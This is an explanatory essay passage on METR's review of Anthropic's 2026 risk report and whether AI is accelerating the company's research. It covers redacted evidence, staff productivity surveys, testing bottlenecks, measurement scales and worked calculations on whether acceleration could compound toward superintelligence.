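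Anthropic was more reserved in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI made research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

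In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it. The worked example also speeds up early, since most of the reduction in reasoning time comes in the first few rounds.

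Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, says many of METR's conclusions match his own. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he defends redacting most of METR's key evidence, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He adds that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its policy. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found it hard to interpret, and METR says much of it had several plausible readings.

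### Is testing holding Anthropic back?

METR considered limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage of tests is about to stop progress, but METR says it isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. As thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of the bottlenecks.

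The finding is also consistent with testing slowing progress. In the two-month example, capability keeps doubling forever, but testing adds 20 months to the first ten rounds. To find out whether testing causes similar delays at Anthropic, investigators would need to know how long researchers wait for results and how much faster they would progress if the results came sooner.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff could fit the idea that such waits matter. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. For the whole process to go twice as fast:

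$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12} = 2$$

This gives $f \approx 0.55$, so AI would be speeding up a little over half the work. If the rest were entirely waiting for training runs and experiments, and nobody could shorten that wait, even an infinitely fast AI could make the process only 2.2 times as fast as it was originally.

But the gap between 12 and 2 could have simpler explanations. The estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers. People may also use AI for extra work that adds little to the final model. And a company can make its researchers more productive without making its models improve faster by the same factor, since ideas get harder to find. The gap is a reason to measure waiting times, but it doesn't show that they are long.

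METR's doubling also concerns the kind of progress that is easiest to test. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes well-specified tasks as those that a program or a language model can grade, and reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. An AI company can run thousands of such well-specified tasks in its own data centre, so any slowdown from testing should be smallest there. METR's assessment is good evidence against the claim that tests always keep progress to its old pace, but it can't show how quickly AI would improve at managing a factory or treating a slow-moving disease.

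Ord's warning that the choice of measure affects how fast progress appears applies here too. A chess program's progress can look linear on the usual rating scale and exponential when measured by its odds of winning, because the rating is a logarithm of those odds. Here, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on a particular index. The same models could show a larger or smaller acceleration on another reasonable scale.

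### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. A calculation of this kind could start from METR's finding, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. If the next two years' worth of progress took six months, the following two years' worth took three months, and so on, another ten years' worth of progress at the old rate would take less than 12 months.

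This follows the same pattern as the example without tests and a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. As Ord describes the model, AI researchers run on computers that they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, and the series reaches a singularity after four years.

A doubled rate alone isn't evidence that this will happen. Anthropic might have gained a one-off benefit from giving its researchers much better coding tools, and progress would then continue at the new rate without speeding up further. According to Infobae, METR also recognises that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, so the result could partly reflect Anthropic catching up or changing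 its priorities.

Each of these doubts has a reasonable reply. Internal surveys and interviews also suggested that AI was having a growing effect, though the surveys are weak evidence. The most recent models pushed the estimate up, as would happen if the acceleration were continuing. Some well-informed people had expected much less. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

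Ord shows why a longer run of data might not settle whether growth has a singularity. The answer depends on what happens in all future rounds, including how far the generation time can fall, and no measurement over a limited period can show that. Growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months would be consistent with either a singularity or rapid growth without one. For forecasting the next few years, it would be more useful to know how the strength of the loop is changing and which parts of a round can't be shortened.

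A fixed testing time can make a large difference even if the acceleration does compound. Suppose two of the past 12 months went to tests that no AI can shorten, and the other ten went to work that takes half as long in each round. The next five rounds would take 7, 4.5, 3.25, 2.6 and 2.3 months. Anthropic would then need almost 20 months to make the progress that would take ten years at the old rate, instead of less than 12 months if the testing time also halved each round. After that, each further two years' worth of progress would take just over two months.
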